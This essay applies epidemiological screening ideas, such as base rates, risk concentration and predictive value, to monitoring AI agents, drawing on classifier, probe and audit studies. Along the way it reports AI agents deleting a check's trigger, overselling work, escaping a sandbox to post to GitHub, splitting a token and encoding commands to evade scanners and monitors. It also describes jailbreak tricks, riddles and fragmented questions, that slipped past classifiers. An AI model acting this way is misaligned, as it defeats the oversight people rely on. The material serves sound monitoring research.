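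The last layer, human review, is expensive, but an Anthropic experiment suggests that automated review can't yet replace it. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research newsletter, describes how Anthropic trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work related to the company, one blatantly and two subtly. A human auditor, working with an automated auditing agent, examined these models and two harmless ones without knowing which was which, and classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone caught only the blatant saboteur. It had produced transcripts that incriminated the other two, but its averages and summaries obscured that evidence until the auditor read the transcripts. This was an audit before deployment, and the saboteurs did not try to hide, so live monitoring could be harder.

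### Why the cheap tests come first

METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyze the Hugging Face incident, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, investigating 10 million sessions would cost $3 billion. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts, and argues that even having a second language model judge everything is too slow and expensive. Thorough methods are therefore affordable only if a cheaper method is used first to select what to investigate.

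*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this ordering saves. The system it describes protects Anthropic's models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It targets misuse by people rather than misaligned behavior by the model, but catching either requires searching a vast amount of harmless traffic.

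An older version used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Attackers got past the prompt classifier by scattering a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asking the model to reassemble it. OpenAI's long-running model had done something similar when it split an authentication token to evade a scanner. Attackers got past the answer classifier by having the model answer in riddles or refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavorings. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to reduce it.

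Suppose the strong classifier uses one unit of compute to read an exchange. In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, a classifier that used about a third as much compute read everything and passed about 10 percent on to the strong one. The cascade therefore used 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.43 units per exchange, and the first stage accounted for 77 percent of that. Replacing the first stage with a probe removes most of this compute. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion. Their probe passed on 5.5 percent of traffic, which brings the total down to about 0.055 units per exchange. This is an eightfold reduction from the first cascade, matching the one they report.

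| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The saving in computing is large and clear, but the evidence on robustness is weaker because it rests on so few successes. At the exchange classifier's rate, testers would have found between one and two serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, so finding one doesn't show that the final system is harder to break. It does suggest that Anthropic gave up little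 protection to save computing.

The final system ran on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in shadow mode, scoring exchanges without blocking them. Out of every million queries, the probe would have sent about 55,000 for further checking, and the system would have refused about 500. A false alarm from the probe therefore usually uses a little more computing, and the user never notices. This lets developers set the first stage to flag queries on slight evidence, which they have good reason to do because later stages never check what the first one misses. Only something like random sampling of unflagged sessions can show how much it misses.

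Over 10 million queries, the monitor would cause 5,000 refusals, more than the 1,100 extra refusals in the earlier example of Astra's biology training. Some of those refusals would block real attempts to get dangerous help, but a monitor doesn't automatically burden fewer people than a training fix.

The probe takes little compute, but it needed two changes to work well enough for this job. It has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to the whole exchange. A harmful answer often has a harmless opening, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for scoring that opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight to the places where the probe's harm score was highest, which largely removed the penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger it. Without either change, attacks succeeded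 roughly three times as often. The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so the final system combines their scores for the exchanges it escalates.

Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design and found a weakness that matters for long agent sessions. According to the newsletter, a probe that averages over an entire long input dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage and misses it. Simple averaging probes missed 99 percent of attacks in long inputs. A design that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result missed 3 percent, without training on long inputs. Google DeepMind's probes matched or beat a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that sent only 8 percent of traffic on to Flash made fewer errors than Flash did when it read everything, and it cost less.

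Neither company's work covered a model that learns during training to evade the probes.

### The charge that monitoring is palliative

Even so, the high-risk strategy leaves the source of new cases in place, as Rose objected. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in a million sessions, and monitoring stops nine of every ten failures. At 10 million sessions a day, one failure a day gets through, and at a billion, 100 do. The monitor has to keep working at the same standard for as long as the model is in use.

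Rose's objection was partly to the effort of screening each new generation, which matters less here. Most of a monitor's recurring cost is computing, and Cunningham and colleagues cut that computing about fortyfold compared with their single exchange classifier. Some of the work also carries over to new models, because a separate classifier reads text and can guard the next model too, although developers would have to retrain a probe, which reads one model's activations. Rose's exception for unknown causes also applies, since developers often don't know why a model fails once in a million sessions. Even when they think they know, they can't confirm that they have removed the cause.

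Monitoring can also help developers find the cause of bad behavior. Goodfire proposes running its probes while a model is still in training. Developers could pause runs in which the model cheats, look for the broken environments and impossible tasks that encourage cheating, and repair them before training continues. This would be like using the pattern of sick children in Marmot's village to find the contaminated well.

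Even someone who agrees with Rose that the causes of incidence should come first has a good reason to keep monitoring, because it helps find causes in this way. But a developer who rewards a model for avoiding the monitor's flags may teach it to hide the behavior rather than stop it.

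## How concentrated the danger is among queries, users and settings

A monitor can prevent harm only in the sessions it watches, so its value depends on *c*, the share of all the risk that those sessions hold. The earlier formula for monitoring used the share of sessions covered as *c*, which is correct only if the watched sessions are as risky on average as the rest. If the monitor again catches a share *s* of the dangerous sessions it watches, and intervention prevents a share *e* of the harm in the ones it catches, targeting averts *c* × *s* × *e* of the harm.

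With *c* = 0.6, *s* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.5, targeting averts 24 percent of the harm. A broad training fix that averts a share *r* = 0.5 prevents about twice as much. If the two work independently, targeting averts 24 percent of the harm that remains after the fix, and together they avert 1 − (1 − 0.24)(1 − 0.5), or 62 percent.

The combined figure changes if the fix works better in some sessions than in others. If all of its benefit fell in the watched sessions, little danger would remain there for the monitor to catch, and the combined figure would be only 54 percent. If the fix instead removed all the danger outside the watched sessions, and enough inside them to reach the same 50 percent, the combined figure would be 70 percent. A monitor on the sessions where danger is concentrated is therefore most useful alongside a fix that reduces the danger spread across the other sessions.

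With these values of *s* and *e*, the monitor alone couldn't match the fix however concentrated the danger was, because even watching every dangerous session would avert only 40 percent. Concentration mainly affects how much monitoring costs. If every session carries the same risk, a developer has to watch 60 percent of them to reach *c* = 0.6. If the danger clusters, watching 1 percent might be enough, and the developer could then afford careful review by strong models and people, which should raise *s* and *e* as well. OpenAI already monitors nearly all of Astra's tool use, so its *c* is probably close to 1 there, and concentration matters more for deciding where to send the expensive reviewers.

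### Offenders, places and victims

The best-known criminological study of this kind of concentration is *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort* (1972), in which Marvin Wolfgang, Robert Figlio and Thorsten Sellin examined the police records of boys born in Philadelphia in 1945. *Prevalence of Delinquency* (Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio, 1990) reports that 16.2 percent of the 9,945 boys had offended once, 12.4 percent two to four times, and 6.3 percent five or more times. These "chronic" offenders made up 18 percent of all the offenders and accounted for about 52 percent of the police contacts. They had about 16 times as many contacts per person as the rest of the cohort.

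Violent crime in Sweden shows a sharper pattern. Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013), in *The 1 % of the population*, linked national registers for 2.39 million people born between 1958 and 1980 and counted their convictions for violent crime from 1973 to 2004. About 3.9 percent had at least one. People with three or more were 1.0 percent of the population and 26 percent of the violent offenders, but they had 63.2 percent of the 234,383 convictions. (These are convictions, not crimes, and they leave out sexual offenses and anything done before the age of 15.)

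Nobody could have listed in advance the 1 percent of Swedes who give a *c* of 0.63, because Falk and colleagues defined the group by convictions that had already happened. The 24,342 people in it had 148,168 convictions, and their first three each account for 73,026 of these. Even a perfect intervention that began right after the third conviction would have prevented only the other 75,142, or 32 percent of the national total, which is about half the headline share. Real policies aimed at frequent offenders would prevent fewer. Similarly, a developer who draws up a watch list from past incidents can't prevent the harm done by the incidents that put an account or a setting on the list.

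*Ravenous wolves revisited*, a systematic review by Martinez, Lee and colleagues (2017), found 73 studies, 30 of which had enough data to analyze. Typically, the most criminally active 10 percent of all people accounted for about 66 percent of crime, while the most active 10 percent of offenders accounted for about 41 percent. The first figure is higher partly because most people commit no crime, so it reflects how rare offending is as well as how unevenly crime is spread among offenders.

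Eck, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Compared to what?*, set these results beside matching reviews of places and victims:

| Unit | Share with no crime | Crime in the top 10% of all units | Crime in the top 10% of units with any crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 73.6% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Possible offenders | 73.0% | 65.6% | 41.3% |
| Possible victims | 82.9% | 73.8% | 34.8% |

The differences between the rows are small enough to be due to chance. Eck and colleagues concluded that whether to focus on places, offenders or victims should depend on where good data and effective interventions exist, rather than on which is most concentrated.

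They also showed that measured concentration depends heavily on the size of the unit. In Cincinnati, the worst 10 percent of addresses had 80 percent of the crime, but when the same crimes were counted by neighborhood, the worst 10 percent had only 38 percent. About 83 percent of addresses had no crime, whereas every neighborhood had some. When they dropped the crime-free addresses, the worst 10 percent of the rest also had 38 percent. AI incidents will likewise look more concentrated if a developer counts them by turn than by session, and more by session than by account.

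### How chance imitates concentration

Suppose 1,000 people commit 100 crimes between them, and each crime is equally likely to be committed by any of them. On average, 1,000 × (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), or about 95 people, will commit at least one crime. So 9.5 percent of the people account for all of the crime, even though everyone is equally prone to it. About five people will commit two or more crimes, and a researcher who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that those five are more prone to crime than the rest.

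In *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar (2020) point out that New York has about 120,000 street segments (which they define as one side of a block) and about 300 homicides a year. Even if every homicide happened on a different segment, 0.25 percent of the segments would account for all of them. Dropping the segments without any crime, the usual remedy, only partly corrects for this. They instead compared the real map with simulations that assigned the crimes to segments at random. In New York, Chicago and Philadelphia, most types of crime were more clustered than chance would produce, but less clustered than earlier research had suggested, sometimes much less. Crime was least concentrated in the neighborhoods that had the most of it.

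The Swedish figures easily pass this kind of test. If 234,383 convictions had been spread at random across 2.39 million people, about 350 people would have had three or more. The actual number was about 70 times as high.

Most figures for severe AI misbehavior can't show whether the risk is concentrated, because there are too few incidents. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 results, so all of the flagged behavior came from 0.06 percent of the tasks. The share would be about that small even if every task carried the same risk, so a developer can't use it to choose which tasks to watch.

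Repeated incidents on one account are more informative. If 100 incidents fell at random on a million equally active accounts, the chance that any account had two would be only about one in 200. An account with two incidents would therefore be good evidence that something about its use is dangerous. But real accounts are not equally active, and one that runs a thousand sessions a day will have more incidents than one that runs one session a week. A fair baseline is the number of incidents each account would have if they fell at random on sessions instead of accounts.

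Hipp and Kim (2017), in *Measuring crime concentration across cities*, used a measure closer to what a developer needs. It is the share of this year's crime that falls on the 5 percent of streets with the most crime last year. Chalfin and colleagues object that this measures something other than concentration, since a city's crime could be highly concentrated in different places each year. The objection is fair if the aim is to describe a single year's crime, but a watch list has to work on future sessions, so for monitoring, this share is the one to use for *c*.

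### The riskiest queries

AI researchers, unlike criminologists, can measure risk by putting the same query to the same model thousands of times and seeing how often it misbehaves. This frequency estimates the query's elicitation probability, which Jones and colleagues used to forecast failures too rare to show up in testing.

Jones and colleagues call the chance of at least one bad output the aggregate risk of a deployment. It equals 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability that query *i* elicits a bad output. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of bad outputs. Two deployments of 100,000 queries could each have an expected number of one and still need different treatment. In one, every query has a probability of one in 100,000, and the aggregate risk is 63 percent. In the other, two queries have a probability of one half, the rest have none, and the aggregate risk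 is 75 percent. Blocking those two queries would remove the risk in the second deployment, but blocking any two queries in the first would barely reduce it.

Jones and colleagues concentrated on the most dangerous queries. Their forecast works like this:

1. Take a sample of queries, perhaps 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
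3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst query in the deployment.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The line means that, if *p* is the worst query's probability, −log *p* shrinks as a power of the number of queries.

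Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and if the trend follows a straight line, it halves again with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 then has a probability of 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 has a probability of 10⁻¹. A developer who asked 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failures, but over 100,000 queries the chance of at least one failure would be about 36 percent. If the pattern held for the whole set, the ten riskiest queries would produce about 74 percent of the expected failures, and the hundred riskiest about 99 percent.

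A flatter line reverses this result. If the exponent shrank by only a tenth at each step, from 5 to 4.5 and so on, the hundred riskiest of 100,000 queries would produce only about 3 percent of the expected failures. The case for retraining, rather than finding the few bad queries, therefore gets stronger as the line gets flatter.

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated how likely several Claude models were to give one specific harmful answer, which takes much less work than sampling and reading many answers. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely that answer would be for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. It was too low, and therefore falsely reassuring, 34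 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues describe risk as often concentrated in the worst queries, but they also found that aggregate risk could be high when no single query had a high elicitation probability, so a developer can't assume that risk will be concentrated.

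A second experiment varied the setting instead of the question. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts covering different fields and personalities. They gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, such as avoiding a temporary shutdown. From a small sample of the system prompts, they tried to predict the highest probability of the misaligned answer under any of them. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. In the harder cases, where no system prompt in the sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18.

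These results show that a developer can learn about the tail from a modest sample if the sample resembles the deployment. Jones and colleagues drew their smaller and larger sets from the same source, and the larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the smaller ones. Real users change what they ask, and attackers do so deliberately. Picking out dangerous answers to multiple-choice questions is also very different from watching an agent at work, and 100,000 queries that one model wrote on request don't show how risk is distributed among real customers.

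### Coding sessions in real use

Better evidence comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), in which Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for examining AI behavior, studied 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. The team looked for monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a check on its work without permission, and overselling, in which it makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. They counted a case as severe if the behavior was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product.

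Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9 percent of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.0 percent of Transluce's own, and severe overselling occurred in 1.8 and 0.1 percent. Each comparison included more than 3,600 sessions from Transluce and more than 4,700 from SWE-chat, so chance can't explain the differences. A developer serving both groups could monitor nearly all of the severe evasion by covering only the SWE-chat users, who ran 58 percent of the sessions.

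Severe evasion in SWE-chat was also concentrated. A rate of 1.9 percent implies about 95 cases, and Zhang reports that one user accounted for almost half of them. Many of the severe cases also shared one scaffold (the software and standing instructions around the model), whose instructions were for the agent to coordinate other agents and not write code itself. In one session, an automatic check stopped the agent from making changes directly, and the agent deleted the check's trigger.

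This finding may support targeting less strongly than it appears to. Zhang suggests that the one user stood out because their sessions contained explicit rules about code review. An agent can evade a review only if someone has asked for one, so the users with the most safeguards offer the most opportunities for evasion and leave the clearest evidence of it. A careless user whose agent put untested code into a product might never appear in the count. Whether the one user's sessions were unusually risky also depends on how many there were. The two groups also differed in their projects and the models they used, so the gap between them may have several causes.

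Zhang's team used Claude Opus 5 to judge the transcripts. While refining the judge's instructions, they had a second model argue against the severe verdicts and reviewed the disagreements themselves. They say a transcript often doesn't show how much a skipped test mattered, and some users seemed content for the agent to skip a step. They counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone was enough to prove it, so the rates probably leave out some severe cases.

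Ordinary failures are spread much more widely. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions, including those in SWE-chat, and counted a failure wherever the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. The chance of a failure was 51.9 percent if the previous session on the same project had one, and 33.6 percent if it did not.

That difference is clear, but using a project's recent history to choose which sessions to watch would be only slightly better than choosing at random. If those two rates stayed constant, about 41 percent of sessions would contain a failure. A developer who watched only the sessions that followed a failure would therefore watch 41 percent of all sessions and see 52 percent of the failures. Watching the same number of sessions at random would catch 41 percent of them.

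The result may be different for severe failures, which are rare and atypical. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 failures, of which 90.5 percent did nothing worse than waste the developer's effort or reduce their trust, and 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. Most of those 11 involved an agent acting without authority, such as publishing a release without confirmation. Eleven cases are too few to show where such failures cluster.

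The type of tool is a somewhat better clue. Developers who use an agent inside a code editor tend to work closely with it, while those who run one from the command line tend to hand over larger tasks. Failures were more frequent in the editor, at 0.132 per turn compared with 0.051 on the command line. But damage outside the project, for example to a live service, occurred in about six of every 1,000 command-line failures and about 1.4 of every 1,000 editor failures. Even with the lower failure rate, a command-line turn was about 1.6 times as likely to cause such damage. A developer who ranked settings by how often users complained would therefore prioritize the editor, even though damage outside the project was more likely on the command line. Tang and colleagues caution that the two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the tool itself may not be the cause.

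In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the author describes using AI for difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and often leaving agents to run for a long time without supervision. The author expects both habits to make misalignment more common and more visible than in typical use. This is one person's experience, but it fits the command-line figures. A developer can observe both of these features of a setting before anything goes wrong.

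### What counts as a repeat offender

Police in Philadelphia could encounter the same chronic offender again, but an AI instance usually ends with its task. It may misbehave several times in a long session, but it can't be monitored after the session ends. To apply the high-risk strategy across sessions, a developer has to find something that persists between them and is linked to higher risk.

One possible high-risk group is a pattern of queries. A query's probability of eliciting a dangerous output stays the same as long as the weights and sampling settings do, whereas human offending peaks in late adolescence and then falls quickly. One dangerous output from a query is therefore an excellent predictor of another if someone repeats the query. But users rarely repeat each other's queries word for word, so the developer has to identify which feature of the query caused the output. For some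 versions of GPT-4o, it was a coding template. Attackers will also reword a query once it stops working.

When people misuse a model, the account is the natural unit to target. Someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent still wants them after the session ends, so closing or restricting the account acts on the source of the danger. When the model itself misbehaves, the account holder is more often the victim. Almost half of the severe evasion in SWE-chat involved one user, who had written rules that the agents broke. Restricting that account would punish the person the monitor is supposed to protect.

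Repeat victims are common in crime too. *Crime Concentration Theory* cites a study in which 1 percent of people experienced 59 percent of personal crime. Criminologists have two main explanations: some people or homes have lasting features that make them easy targets, or the first crime may make the next one more likely, as when a burglar returns to a house they already know. Either could explain why failures persist within a coding project. The project may have confusing instructions that mislead every agent, or one agent may leave behind broken code or a false progress report that misleads the next. The developer should repair the instructions in the first case and clean up thoroughly after each failure in the second.

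A setting, such as a system prompt, a scaffold or a set of tools, may be the most useful thing to target. It lasts for many sessions, the developer can often see it in advance, and someone can change it. If the scaffold in Zhang's study does cause agents to evade checks, rewriting it would help everyone who uses it. That would be a population-wide strategy on a small scale, much like the engineering works in one of Marmot's villages. The rewrite would also change harmless sessions in that setting, but not sessions in other settings.

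The last candidate is the model version. All instances of a model run on the same weights, so in one sense a single offender is responsible for every case, and retraining it is the targeted strategy. Retraining counts as population-wide if the population is the instances of one model, and as high-risk if the population is all the models in service. A developer with several models in service could retire the worst of them, but the differences between versions may be modest. The rates of hateful content that Williams and colleagues found in the GPT-5 series varied by a factor of about 3.4, compared with the factor of 16 between Philadelphia's chronic offenders and the other boys. Shared weights also mean that many instances may fail at once, which could not be predicted by counting past offenses.

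A developer could compare these candidates with Hipp and Kim's method by ranking accounts, scaffolds and types of query by last month's incidents, then checking how many of this month's incidents fall in the top 1 percent of each ranking. Everyday failures would provide plenty of data, but there might be only 17 severe incidents in a month. If five of those fell in the top 1 percent of scaffolds, the true share could plausibly be anything from 10 to 56 percent. With *s* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.5, watching those scaffolds would then avert between 4 and 22 percent of the harm.

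## Whether monitors can pick out the rare dangerous instance

The calculations so far assume that a monitor catches 80 percent of the dangerous sessions it reads. Any monitor could catch all of them by flagging every session, so a monitor's value also depends on how many harmless sessions it flags. When dangerous behavior is very rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags by more than a thousand to one, even if the monitor is accurate by ordinary standards.

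### Ten dangerous sessions among 10 million

Epidemiologists describe a screening test by its sensitivity and specificity. For a monitor, sensitivity is the share of dangerous sessions it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless sessions it leaves unflagged. Someone who receives an alert needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged sessions that are dangerous.

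Suppose a model runs 10 million sessions and 10 of them are dangerous, a base rate of one in a million. The monitor has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 10,000 | 10,008 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,989,990 | 9,989,992 |
| Total | 10 | 9,999,990 | 10,000,000 |

The monitor finds eight of the ten dangerous sessions, but only 8 of its 10,008 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 0.08 percent.

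The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The chance that a flagged session is dangerous equals the chance that a session is both dangerous and flagged, divided by the chance that it is flagged at all. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate (1 minus the specificity), then:

positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

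The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a session is dangerous by *s*/*f*, which here is 0.8/0.001, or 800. That is strong evidence, but it raises odds of 1 to 1,000,000 to only 1 to 1,250.

Better sensitivity would barely help with this problem. Even a monitor that caught all ten dangerous sessions would have a positive predictive value of only 0.1 percent. To make half of its flags correct at the original sensitivity, the developer would have to cut false alarms to eight in 10 million sessions.

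Medical screening for rare diseases can also produce far more false positives than true ones. *Metabolic system alterations in pancreatic cancer patient serum* considers a blood test for pancreatic cancer, which about 9.5 in 100,000 people develop each year. With a specificity of 95 percent and a sensitivity near 90 percent, only about 8.6 of every 5,000 positive results (0.17 percent) would be correct. The paper still argues for the test, because people who test positive have 18 times the usual risk, which is about three times the level at which guidelines already recommend examining people for colorectal cancer.

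A monitor with a low predictive value can still be useful if checking each flag takes little work. Spending ten minutes on each of the 10,008 flagged sessions would take a person about 1,670 hours, or about 210 hours for each dangerous session found. That much review might be acceptable if the failure could kill people. Stopping all 10,008 sessions automatically would be much harder to defend.

Some measures of monitoring leave out the base rate. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers multiply a monitor's sensitivity by its specificity, so a monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25. The monitor in the example scores 0.80. One with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent would score 0.86, but it would raise 500,000 false alarms to find nine dangerous sessions. The measure suits the researchers' purpose of comparing how visible misbehavior is under different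 conditions, such as longer or shorter chains of thought, but it is a poor guide to choosing a monitor for a one-in-a-million event.

### What a second test adds

Doctors don't treat a positive screening result as a diagnosis. Screening identifies a smaller group who should have further tests, as *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* explains. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, treats its monitor's flags similarly. A flag means someone should review the agent's actions, but doesn't establish that the agent went against its instructions.

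Suppose the developer runs a second test on the 10,008 flagged sessions. It is as accurate as the first, and its errors are independent of the first test's errors. On average, it confirms 6.4 of the eight dangerous sessions and only ten of the 10,000 false alarms:

| Tests a session must fail | Dangerous sessions found | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
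| Two | 6.4 | 10 | 39% |
| Three | 5.1 | 0.01 | 99.8% |

Running two inexpensive tests in a row could therefore reduce an unmanageable number of alerts to a set that a person can read in an afternoon, but each test misses a fifth of the dangerous sessions that reach it. A developer more worried about misses can instead act on a flag from either test. If the tests' errors are independent, this would catch 96 percent of dangerous sessions but raise about 20,000 false alarms.

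Independence means the second test is no more likely to flag a harmless session that the first test flagged than any other harmless session. In practice, it usually is more likely to. An agent helping a security engineer attack a test server can look like a criminal's accomplice to any monitor that has no information about the engineer's assignment. If only 1 percent of the first test's false alarms are of this kind, and the second test flags them all, about 110 false alarms remain instead of ten, and the positive predictive value falls from 39 percent to 5.5 percent.

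Different tests can also miss the same cases. Hall and Thompson repeat METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the AI models METR used in the Hugging Face investigation, frequently accepted the agent's own view of events without question when reviewing transcripts. Such a reviewer is most likely to clear a session in which the agent justifies its actions well, and a second reviewer built on the same model will probably clear it too.

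The remedy is to combine tests that rely on different evidence, which adds more than a second opinion on the same transcript. For example, Goodfire's activation probes and a monitor of written reasoning make at least partly different errors. OpenAI runs several monitors on each internal coding session, including some based on older models. Its investigative agents should also help, because they gather their own evidence.

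### Predicting danger and detecting it

Instead of reading every session, a developer could try to predict which ones are likely to go wrong. The developer might score each session before it starts, based on its tools, its expected length and the wording of its system prompt. Epidemiologists have studied a similar approach, using risk factors such as cholesterol to predict disease, and the results are discouraging.

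Nicholas Wald, Allan Hackshaw and Chris Frost (1999), in *When can a risk factor be used as a worthwhile screening test?*, examined how strongly a risk factor must be associated with a disease to identify who will get it. Researchers often measure this by comparing the fifth of people with the highest values to the fifth with the lowest. Suppose the odds of disease are ten times as high in the top fifth as in the bottom fifth, which most people would call a strong risk factor. If doctors set the cutoff so that 5 percent of unaffected people test positive, and the values follow bell curves of equal width in both the affected and unaffected groups, the test finds only about 20 percent of the people who will get the disease. Wald and his colleagues showed that even if the odds were 200 times as high, the test would find only about 56 percent.

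Comparing the top and bottom fifths is misleading because it leaves out everyone in between. When the odds differ tenfold, about 49 percent of cases come from the top fifth and 5 percent from the bottom, so the other 46 percent come from the middle three fifths. There, people who will fall ill have much the same values as people who won't. *Limitations of the odds ratio* similarly concludes that a single measure of association does not meaningfully describe how well a marker classifies people.

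A risk score with a 200-fold difference in odds would be remarkable for AI sessions. At a 5 percent false positive rate, it would still flag about 500,000 of the 10 million sessions and catch only five or six of the ten dangerous ones.

Detecting a dangerous session under way differs from predicting one, because the monitor has evidence of the behavior itself. Many harmless sessions involve long tasks and powerful tools, but very few involve an agent disguising a password to get it past a scanner. On the scale Wald and his colleagues used, a monitor with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent corresponds to roughly a millionfold difference in odds. Nothing known about a session before it starts is likely to be that informative.

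In one incident, OpenAI asked its long-running model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post the results only to Slack. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox (the restricted environment meant to keep it off the public internet) and then uploaded its work. Little about the request would have stood out beforehand, but a monitor could have noticed the problem during the hour the model spent trying to get around the sandbox.

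Prediction can still make detection more useful. In the earlier example, the 10,000 high-risk sessions each had a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure. With the same monitor, a flag on one of these sessions has a 7.4 percent chance of being correct, compared with 0.08 percent at a base rate of one in a million. A developer can send flags from risky settings to a person and flags from ordinary ones to another automated test. The developer could also lower the threshold for a flag in risky settings, since extra false alarms among 10,000 sessions add little review work.

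Some dangerous behavior looks like an ordinary mistake even while it is happening. For example, an agent may write code that passes a user's text straight to a database, which lets attackers insert their own commands. If the agent's written reasoning doesn't reveal whether it did this deliberately or overlooked the danger, a monitor that reads only the transcript may have no way to distinguish the two. The monitor can still flag the unsafe code, which is enough to prevent the harm but not to establish whether the model is misaligned.

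### Correct flags that prevent nothing

Screening can also lead to overdiagnosis, which means finding disease that would never have made the patient ill. Some prostate cancers, for example, grow so slowly that the man would have died of something else before having any symptoms. Overdiagnosis differs from a false alarm because the cancer is real, but the patient still gets the anxiety and side effects of treatment without any benefit.

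A monitor overdiagnoses when it correctly flags misaligned behavior that would have done no harm. The failures that OpenAI's new safeguards missed in its replay test give an idea of what such behavior looks like. In one, the model started a second coding session with its permission checks turned off, although the task didn't require that. In another, it tried to log in to colleagues' machines without a good reason, but failed. A monitor that stopped these sessions would have correctly flagged misaligned behavior but prevented little harm.

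Deciding which failures belong in this group can be hard. In a third case that OpenAI rated low-severity, the model ran a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on the machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so a developer who judges severity by outcome will call the case harmless, even though the same command might work next time.

The World Health Organization's 1968 criteria for screening programs include an adequate understanding of a disease's natural history, meaning how it develops untreated. Doctors can't ethically leave cancers untreated just to learn this. AI developers can get this kind of information about a flagged session more easily, by copying it into a sandbox with imitation tools and letting it continue many times. The share of copies that end in serious harm is an estimate of how likely the session was to cause such harm if nobody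 intervened. One replay isn't enough, since OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always repeat the misaligned action, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstructed environment is imperfect.

Overdiagnosis makes a monitor look better than it is. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10 million sessions evade a rule in some minor way, and the developer counts all of these as dangerous. The same monitor now makes 800 correct flags, and its positive predictive value rises from 0.08 percent to 7.4 percent, but it prevents no additional serious harm. To find out how much harm monitoring prevents, the developer has to measure sensitivity among the sessions that would have done harm, which may be harder or easier to spot than the rest.

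### Results from real monitors

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. Its most capable model at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agents saw and did, including their chains of thought. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. Over tens of millions of sessions, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. It found agents encoding commands to get around monitors, calling other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI reported no sabotage or scheming.

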